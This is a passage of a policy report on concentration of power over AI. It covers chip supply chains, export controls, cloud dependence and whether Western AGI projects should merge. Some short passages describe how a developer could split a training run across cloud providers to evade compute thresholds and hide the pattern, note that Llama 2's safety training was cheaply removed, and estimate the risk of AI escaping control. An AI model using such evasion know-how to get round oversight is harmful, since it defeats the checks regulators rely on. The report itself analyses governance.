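Companies often refuse to cooperate. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "adversarial interoperability" for products that work with an existing one without its maker's permission. Examples include cheap ink cartridges for another company's printer and Apple's office programs, which can open Microsoft's files because engineers worked out the formats. Buterin recommends the practice in "Balance of power". Its great advantage is that it needs no regulator. Legislators mainly have to stop helping the incumbent, for instance by narrowing the 1998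 American law that forbids breaking many digital locks.

The method creates a security risk, because an unofficial messaging program that logs in for its user can also read what her friends wrote to her in confidence. Makers can also keep changing their products to break the unofficial ones. The method works best on products people physically have, because rivals can take those apart, which they can't do with an AI model that a company keeps on its own servers.

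All of these remedy domination by giving the weaker party a usable way out. They fail if there is nowhere better to go, as when the customer fears a government that every supplier obeys.

### Mandated diffusion

Buterin's proposals for forcing technology and know-how to spread start from policies that he thinks already do this:

- The European Union requires phones and many other devices to use the same charging port.
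- China has pressed foreign companies to share technology with local partners.
- The United States tried to ban non-compete agreements, which stop workers from taking what they know to a rival.
- Under "copyleft" software licences, anybody who distributes a modified version of a program must publish its source code.

These policies work in different ways. The charging rule made cables interchangeable without revealing anyone's secrets. China's policy transferred secrets, but mainly to Chinese companies, so it may have concentrated power within China while spreading it worldwide. The American ban would have spread knowledge most widely, through thousands of workers changing jobs, but a federal court struck it down in 2024 before it took effect.

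Buterin also suggests a tax that would be higher for more proprietary products and zero if the maker shared the technology, for example by making it open source. He models it on the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers of some goods pay for the emissions from producing them.

Suppose that a product earns $100 million a year and the tax is 10 per cent of that, or $10 million. Its maker would publish its secrets if they added $5 million to annual profit, but would keep them and pay the tax if they added $50 million. A single rate would therefore lead companies to publish their least profitable secrets and leave the most powerful companies as they were. To avoid this, the rate would also have to rise with a company's market power. Officials would have to measure how proprietary each product is, and companies would dispute the results.

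Forced diffusion is mainly useful against entrenchment, because it lets rivals copy a leader faster, but it also weakens the incentive to invent. It is the wrong remedy for dangerous knowledge, because nobody can take that knowledge back once it has spread.

### Can a central institution spread power?

Most of these remedies need a strong central institution to enforce them. The best argument that such an institution can spread power is the example of a court. Judges have a near-monopoly on settling legal disputes, yet a tenant who sues can stop an illegal eviction that she could not have resisted alone. The judges have moved power from her landlord to her. They don't take over the landlord's power themselves, because they must wait for somebody to bring a case, apply rules that other people wrote, give reasons in public, and keep nothing of what they award.

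Critics reply that regulation usually protects the companies it should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. From 1938 to 1978, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge, and it did not admit one new major airline. Even rules written in good faith can favour large companies. A $10 million safety test costs a tenth of a company's annual revenue if it earns $100 million a year, but only a ten-thousandth if it earns $100 billion.

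Both sides are right about the institutions they have in mind. The Board could keep new airlines out, so existing airlines had a strong reason to seek its members' favour, while the passengers who would have gained from a new airline had no case to bring. A tenant can take a landlord to court, and the court doesn't decide who may become a landlord. A central institution is therefore more likely to spread power if the weaker party can make it act and if it doesn't control who may enter the business.

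Some technologies are dangerous enough to need a licence, and public rules and a right of appeal are then the best protection for newcomers. Stanger describes an American arrangement that has neither. Under an executive order of June 2026, AI companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency selects. The tests are classified, and officials showed the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There may be good reasons to keep a test for cyberweapons secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep small developers from knowing what rules their largest competitors have to meet.

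### One Western AI project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a choice that involves nearly all these considerations. It asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI companies into one project, as some people want. The stakes could be very high. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, and stop anyone else from catching up.

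The strongest argument for merging companies into one project is that rivals have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A merger would remove that rivalry, though regulation could also reduce it. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies inspect each other's systems for faults and may win customers by being safer.

The race with China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a larger lead by pooling its chips, and it could use that lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment. A country that is a year ahead can pause for several months, far longer than one that is only a month ahead. But China might pool its own chips in response. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause.

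It is also unclear how a merger would affect the security of the models' weights. A merged project would have fewer systems to guard, more money and closer government help. It would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep out less capable thieves than to keep out China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive. The government could also require strict security from several companies without merging them.

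Forethought bases its conclusion on the remaining consideration, concentration of power. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would face no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to the public, and it would work more closely with the president, so the two centres of power might merge. Its designers could include safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could later reverse them, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive.

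The analysis concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though this is very uncertain. It also concludes that the difference between a good and a bad version of either plan probably matters more than the number of projects.

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance that at least one of three projects would do so is about 14 per cent, or somewhat less if they shared methods and staff. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates, and accepts that a higher figure could change its answer. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has good reason to want fewer projects, and may also welcome the slowness that Forethought counts as a drawback.

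A merger isn't inevitable either. If training a leading model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers can split the market and both make a profit. If the market is worth only $150 billion, the second would lose money. An evaluator should therefore watch the ratio of revenue to training costs, because a ratio that stays below two would push developers towards a single project, regardless of what anyone prefers.

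The analysis is most useful for its mixed designs. In one, a central project does only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, and must share models close to its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. In another, several companies compete, but each needs a common body's approval before it trains a much more capable model. A further rule would require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Like the shared crime laboratory, these designs centralise a few tasks and leave the rest to many organisations. Competition under a common veto looks like the best of them, because the veto covers the step where one reckless developer's mistake could harm everyone, and competition makes it harder for whoever holds the veto to take control of the other tasks.

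People at Forethought start from different plans. A later Forethought working note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), considers the case for a joint project between countries and describes the best form it could take.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom asks who should own AGI projects and takes no side on how many there should be. Under open global investment, one or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The companies and the government would each have substantial power, so each could check the other. Foreign investors would share in the profits, which might give rival countries less reason to race. Bostrom presents this arrangement as close to how things already work, and says he offers it for comparison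 with other plans rather than from strong conviction.

Bostrom supports this with a calculation of inequality. He estimates the Gini coefficient for global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 is complete inequality. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because nearly 96 per cent of the world would have nothing. So even very unequal share ownership would spread ownership of AGI more widely than nationalisation would.

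This is a fair reply to people who assume that public ownership is always more inclusive. But it is about who benefits, and control can be much more concentrated than the benefits. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others, reserved for founders and other key parties, carry a thousand. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, each with a thousand votes, and everybody else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread, but the basic plan doesn't guarantee this.

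The plan works best against expropriation and rivalry between states. It does much less to stop the people running a company from using its systems to take power, and Forethought's concern with independent competitors is more relevant to that danger. The two proposals are compatible, since several companies could be open to investors everywhere and still need a common body's approval for their most dangerous work.

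### A short decision guide

The choice starts with the harm, then the row that best fits the counts and measurements from the earlier steps. The last column of that row gives the first arrangement to try. More than one row may apply. If two rows give opposite arrangements, the one that is easier to reverse is preferable, and the forecast from the fifth step is the basis for setting a date to check whether it still works.

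| Main harm | Who can act and who can block | Where control is concentrated | Arrangement to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | One holder acts and nobody can block | One supplier, and a second would be wasteful | An overseer the holder cannot dismiss, with a duty to serve everyone |
| Domination | Users can refuse only at great cost | Several suppliers, but leaving is expensive | Portability, interoperability and legal room for unofficial products |
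| Lost knowledge | A central office decides and local people cannot change the rules | In decisions that depend on local facts | Polycentric governance, with a few shared services and basic rights kept central |
| Error | One holder's decision takes effect everywhere | One supplier, though several could survive | Competition law, and buyers who use more than one independent supplier |
| Entrenchment | The holder could disable whoever might block it | One leader, and the gap is growing | Shared keys for drastic actions, and mandated diffusion of knowledge that is safe to release |
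| Catastrophic misuse by any one holder | Many can act alone and nobody can block | Widely spread | Fewer holders, approval by several independent parties, and outside oversight of those parties |

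## Chips: judge a supply chain with few suppliers

AI chips fit two rows of the guide. A handful of companies make them, and a government with authority over those companies can cut off almost any developer in the world, which is a form of domination. But having so few suppliers also lets a government find and stop a dangerous AI project, so spreading chip supply could weaken a defence against catastrophic misuse.

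### The chain from machine to data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced factories rely on. TSMC, in Taiwan, runs most of those factories and makes chips to other companies' designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors. Cloud providers and AI developers buy the finished chips, often tens of thousands at a time.

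Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that in 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the other 10 per cent. That gives an HHI of

90² + 10² = 8,200,

more than four times the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated. These shares are old, and they leave out factories that make chips only for their owners, so the index describes the market of 2020. But if TSMC had since fallen to 60 per cent, with two rivals on 20 per cent each, the index would still be 4,400.

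The other stages are concentrated too. The index for EUV machines is 10,000. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of sales of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use, so the index for that stage is above 8,100. Even if the three memory makers split their market equally, its index would be 3,333. There are more buyers, since tens of organisations develop frontier AI.

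Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because a chip needs every stage. No company in the chain can make an advanced chip by itself, but either ASML or TSMC could stop most production. A single memory maker could not, as long as the other two had spare capacity.

| Holder | Price | Allocate | Refuse | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | EUV machines | Which factory gets the next machine | New machines, parts and servicing | How its machines run, when its engineers service them |
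| TSMC | Advanced manufacturing | Whose designs get factory time | New orders | What each customer orders |
| Memory makers | Memory, limited by competition among the three | Who gets memory in a shortage | New orders, though a customer can try the other two | What each customer orders |
| Nvidia | Its processors | Which buyers get new chips first | New chips and support | Where some chips are, through its tracking software |
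| Large buyers | Rent for the chips they own | Who may use those chips | Access to those chips | Some of what their tenants do |
| US government | Nothing directly | Which countries and companies may buy | Export licences | Sales records and audits |

The American government has power over the supply chain, even though it makes none of these products, because nearly all advanced factories use American technology and the government claims legal authority over what they make with it.

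### Why governments can control compute

Governments struggle to control data, algorithms and trained models, because anyone with a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern for four reasons:

- Inspectors can detect it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate, the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.
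- Owners can exclude people from it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect a user, and two people can't use the same processing capacity at the same time.
- Officials can quantify it. They can count chips and work out from the specifications how much calculation the chips can do.
- Few companies make the chips, so a regulator has few places to check.

A government can use these features to see who is building powerful AI, to steer chips towards useful projects, or to enforce a rule. For example, it could require a safety test before any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. In early 2024 that much rented compute cost at least $100 million, so the rule would affect only large companies, and their cloud providers could report or halt an untested run. Waiting until a developer releases the model might be too late, because thieves could copy the weights before then and run the model on far fewer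 chips than it took to train.

Control over compute weakens with time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold eventually misses models as capable as those it first covered. Some dangerous models never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one processor. Compute rules can restrain the next frontier model, but they do little about models people have already downloaded.

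### Safeguards against the controller

An abusive government would find the same features useful. If it can locate an unsafe data centre, it can also locate one that belongs to a political opponent and have it disconnected. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and warn that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, that companies might capture the regulator, and that rulers have often used central control to suppress dissent. They also observed in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political ends. This gives some reassurance about abuse but not about domination, because the providers would still have the power to do so.

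They propose five safeguards:

1. Leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone. Data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022, so narrow rules are feasible.
2. Monitor in ways that reveal as little as possible. An inspector might learn only whether a data centre had complied.
3. Restrict compute in advance only where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
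4. Review the thresholds and the list of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Write limits on the regulator into law, with public consultation, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and published reports.

The paper also discusses building shared keys into chips, so that a very large training run could start only after several parties approved it. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks. Every party with a veto would gain enormous power over what anyone may build. Sastry and colleagues consider the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

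### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. By late 2026 it was licensing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, but not its newer Blackwell chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

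Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, though BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will supply more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*,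 2026).

The control still applies after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre with chips already installed needs permission if it later starts supplying these customers above the limit. Advanced chips also need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though many American-owned recipients are exempt.

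The rule also restricts some potential rivals to Nvidia. Factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

For a Malaysian data centre operator, this is domination in practice. Even if the company bought its chips lawfully and has never served a Chinese customer, it needs Washington's permission to buy more, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia may not need it. The company can comment on the rule but can't vote out the officials who wrote it.

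The rule includes some of the proposed safeguards. The limit exempts small customers, and exporters must keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, which is less intrusive than recording what those customers compute. But the rule took effect two months before the deadline for public comments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court might therefore ask whether BIS already had the power it is using.

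As of early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three further measures to the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the controls. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and would let Washington impose limits on foreign companies such as ASML if negotiations failed. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them.

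Giving Congress a larger role in chip controls adds a second body that can object. But it could also make the controls harder for a future administration to loosen, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The change would limit the president's discretion without giving the companies shut out of the market any new way to appeal.

### Location checks and remote disabling

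Smugglers typically buy chips through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and send them on to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

One way to catch this is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The check also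 doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company that rents one in Malaysia.

When the Chip Security Act's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

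On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is strong evidence that tracking is technically feasible, but a determined smuggler could still disconnect the chips or decline to run the software.

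China's objection concerns control of the chips as well as their location. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and never should, because hackers could exploit such features. To support the new bills, American lawmakers have cited more recent allegations of espionage involving Nvidia. China's foreign ministry said these allegations were unfounded and meant to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

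The Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Sastry and colleagues describe how such a system might work. Each chip would hold a digital certificate that a regulator periodically renews, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired.

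Expiring certificates would transfer much more power than location checks would. In the earlier hospital example, the chip designer could cut off only the supply of new chips. Whoever controlled certificate renewals could also switch off chips that customers already owned, and a fault in the renewal system could stop thousands of data centres at once.

If chips stop working unless someone renews their authorisation, a smuggler gains nothing by disconnecting them, but one official can shut them down by doing nothing. If they keep working until, for example, four of six independent keyholders order a shutdown, no single government can abuse the system, but a smuggler can keep the chips running by blocking the order. Location checks avoid this trade-off and address smuggling with much less risk of domination.

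### Rival chips and public compute

More chip designers would weaken Nvidia's power over prices. If Nvidia's share fell to 50 per cent and two rivals had 25 per cent each, the HHI for chip design would drop to 3,750. But if TSMC made all three companies' chips on ASML's machines, those two suppliers could still stop production, and the US government could still refuse export licences.

New factories would do more to spread the power to refuse, but they will take much longer. EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a new manufacturer must find enough customers to keep very expensive equipment running. TSMC will probably still make more than half of the most advanced contract-made chips in 2031.

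Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own complete supply chain. If it succeeds, a Malaysian buyer could choose between an American and a Chinese supplier, and would have less to fear from either government. But a Chinese developer would mainly come to depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

Governments can also buy compute and share it out. Garrido-Merchán cites the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which offer researchers publicly funded capacity. The BigScience collaboration used public supercomputers to train an openly licensed language model. Such programmes help people who can't afford a large cluster, and they move some of the power to allocate compute from companies to public bodies. They don't reduce a chip supplier's power to set prices or refuse sales, because governments have to buy from the same suppliers. The programmes also need an independent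 way to choose projects, because computing time given to one team is unavailable to others.

### Training spread over many sites

A more radical possibility is to train large models without a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the computers and nobody is in overall charge. Only decentralised training spreads control. Distributed training may help the largest companies stay ahead, because they no longer need to find enough electricity in one place.

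Both depend on reducing how much the sites must communicate. In ordinary training, many copies of the model learn from different data, and the machines combine their corrections after every batch. This works inside a data centre with very fast connections. Over the internet, the machines would spend most of their time waiting. Newer methods work like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the data.
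2. Each site trains its own copy for several hundred batches without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it has now, and sends only the difference.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Everyone starts the next round from the updated model.

A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each batch needs 5 seconds of calculation and the sites exchange updates after every batch, they spend 97 per cent of their time waiting. If they exchange updates after every 500 batches, waiting falls to 6 per cent. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them may give a worse model.

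This method still requires every site to train the whole model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) tests a way for each worker to train only one block of the model. The worker teaches its block to recover the right text from a version with random noise added, and the system averages the updates for each block. On a small test, the prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a simulated network, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of the updates arrived on time. The system's developers ran these experiments themselves, at a tiny scale. They also report a test with a 75.8-billion-parameter model, but it involved running the model across several machines, not training it.

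The largest decentralised training runs that Kryś and colleagues describe took place before July 2025 and produced models with about 10 billion parameters. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size. One of them, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10²² operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, over 300 times as many. Decentralised runs have probably grown since July 2025, but so has frontier training.

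These training methods could still undermine oversight. A developer who wanted to avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could divide a run among ten cloud providers, each of which would see only a tenth of it. The new American rule counts linked data centres together, but officials first have to notice the link. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. To detect a split run, cloud providers would have to share information about their customers.

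A fully decentralised run would also be hard to stop. If officials shut down some machines, the rest could reorganise and continue, and there would be no operator to order to stop. No system had achieved this when Kryś and colleagues wrote. They expect large companies to keep their lead, because decentralised training still needs a great many chips, and companies that own more of them can adopt the same methods.

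### Who would gain and lose power

If chip supply were less concentrated, buyers would have more bargaining power, and Nvidia and TSMC would find it harder to overcharge them or favour particular customers. That would be a clear improvement if the concern is that suppliers will abuse their power.

On domination, countries that now need the American government's permission to buy chips would gain the most, and that government would lose the most. But a second American designer would not help the Malaysian data centre, which needs either a supplier that answers to a different government or a right to appeal against the American one.

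Nearly everybody would be safer from a single failure if advanced chips came from three equal manufacturers in different regions. On the 2020 shares, an earthquake or war that stopped TSMC would remove nine-tenths of contract manufacturing for these chips. With three such manufacturers, losing one would remove a third. Scattered knowledge is a weaker reason to spread control here, because designing and making chips depends on specialists wherever it happens. However, American officials may be badly placed to judge distant data centres.

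More suppliers would make it harder for one government or company to entrench itself by denying chips to its rivals. Other powerful actors, such as large cloud companies and the Chinese state, would probably benefit first, and their customers or citizens might gain very little.

If several countries could each supply advanced chips, the main loss would be a means of stopping catastrophic misuse, because a reckless developer refused by one country could buy from another. But concentrated supply is only one of the four features that make compute governable. A 100-megawatt data centre would be just as easy to find, measure and disconnect whoever made its chips, so the countries that host such centres could still agree to report the biggest training runs. Decentralised training threatens those other three features too, so having more chipmakers in more countries is a safer way to spread control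 over compute.

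## Clouds: judge dependence on a few providers

Most organisations that use AI rent the chips it runs on, along with storage, databases and login systems, from a cloud provider. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. A provider's machines may fail, the provider may close a customer's account, or a government may force it to hand over the customer's data. A remedy for one of these dangers may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

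### Failure

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services that depended on them, including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. The outage lasted over 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

The cause was a mistake in an address list. Computers find DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other AWS services rely on, by looking up its address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, one program regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program put them into use. The failure then went like this:

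1. One copy fell far behind while it was installing an old list.
2. Another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting out-of-date ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one. It had checked that its list was the latest, but that was before the delay.
4. The clean-up deleted the old list, which was now the one in use, so DynamoDB had no address at all.

AWS ran three copies so that the system would keep working if one broke. But all three ran the same software and could change the same record, and a clash between two of them caused the outage.

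Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. By then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost control of many of them, and it became overloaded as it worked through the backlog. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and launches of new servers did not fully return to normal until the next afternoon. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region, not only Virginia, could not run queries on Redshift, another AWS database, if they used one common type of login.

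This is the kind of harm described as error in the first step, and spreading the work over more providers would limit it. But smaller providers might fail more often. Suppose that a thousand hospitals each lose 15 hours a year in one shared outage, and would each lose 30 hours, at different times, if they ran their own machines. Patients might still be safer with the separate outages, because a hospital whose systems are down could send urgent cases to a nearby one. A photo-sharing company doesn't have this reason to prefer longer, scattered outages.

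### Cut-off

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", but had never stopped serving the court. Both accounts could be true, and it remains unclear who cut off Khan's email. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package, so the court evidently thought the risk of losing service was real.

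That September, Microsoft used the same power for a purpose many people approved of. The Guardian and two Israeli publications had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and disabled some of the cloud and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. It said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

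Many people who objected to Khan's disconnection welcomed this decision, while others supported the first and objected to the second. Neither group can consistently say that a cloud provider should have no power to cut anyone off, but both can ask for a fair procedure. In both cases, Microsoft could cut off a customer's service without the agreement of an independent body. A government could require providers to give notice, reasons, time to retrieve data and a right of appeal, with an exception for customers who are currently causing serious harm. That rule would have slowed Microsoft down in both cases.

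Being cut off by a cloud provider also hurts some customers much more than others. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report, well before Microsoft acted. A small charity with one part-time technician could not have moved its data that quickly.

### Compelled access

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. Storing data abroad with such a provider therefore does not put it beyond the reach of American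 courts.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. His answer is evidence of domination more than of abuse. American investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read emails, and a provider can challenge some orders. But a French ministry has no vote in the country that makes those rules, and may never learn that a search took place.

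Encryption helps if only the customer holds the key, since the provider can then hand over only unreadable files. This works well for backups but less well for services that have to process the data, because the provider's machines usually need to decrypt it first.

### How concentrated the market is

| Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% |
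| Europe, as reported in late 2026 | 30% | 25% | Not given |
| UK and European Economic Area, raw computing, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| UK and European Economic Area, development platforms, 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

The world figures come from the analysts Synergy Research Group, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The European figures come from TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026). The last two rows give the latest detailed figures for Britain, from the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA treated the UK and its European neighbours as one market.

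The world market shares give an HHI of about 1,350, well below the American threshold of 1,800. In the British figures for raw computing, taking the share at the low end of each range still gives an HHI above 1,800. A London hospital therefore has much less choice than the world figures suggest.

The three leaders' combined world share is now 61 per cent, down from the 63 per cent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier. New companies that specialise in renting out AI chips have been growing very fast, and AI services now make up about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

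Some newcomers are also less independent than they look. Anthropic itself now has 2 per cent of the world market, but it has long relied on Amazon's and Google's data centres. A customer who moves from AWS to Anthropic may still be using Amazon's machines.

### What the British regulator found

The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. As an illustration, the regulator calculated that prices 5 per cent too high would cost customers about £500 million a year.

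Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year. The CMA found that customers faced real obstacles to switching. Providers charged "egress fees" to move data out, their services worked in incompatible ways, and staff trained on one cloud lacked the skills for another. Satisfaction may also explain the low rate, as many customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they got. The CMA cleared some of the large providers' practices, including discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. It found that rivals could profitably compete with those discounts.

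Its other main finding concerned Microsoft's software. Many organisations can't or won't give up products such as Windows Server, and Microsoft licenses these to AWS and Google for use on their clouds. For some products, Microsoft charged these rivals more than it charged some of its own cloud customers. It could therefore use its power in software to weaken competition in cloud services, which cloud market shares alone would not show.

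The investigators recommended that the regulator consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal label that would let it impose tailored rules on them. It chose a milder course, which the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) set out in March. Both companies agreed to:

- charge British customers no egress fees for at least 180 days when they leave, even if they move only one service;
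- charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses side by side;
- connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

The first two became contractual rights, so customers don't have to rely on the companies' goodwill. The regulator saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and it opened an investigation into the company's business software in May.

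In October the CMA reported that switching fees had gone but that obstacles remained, such as managing logins across clouds. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. Microsoft disputed the regulator's view and said its products were open and interoperable (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*). A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The designation would let the regulator act on how Microsoft licenses its software for rival clouds, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes. A full investigation of the clouds remains possible.

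### What it costs to leave

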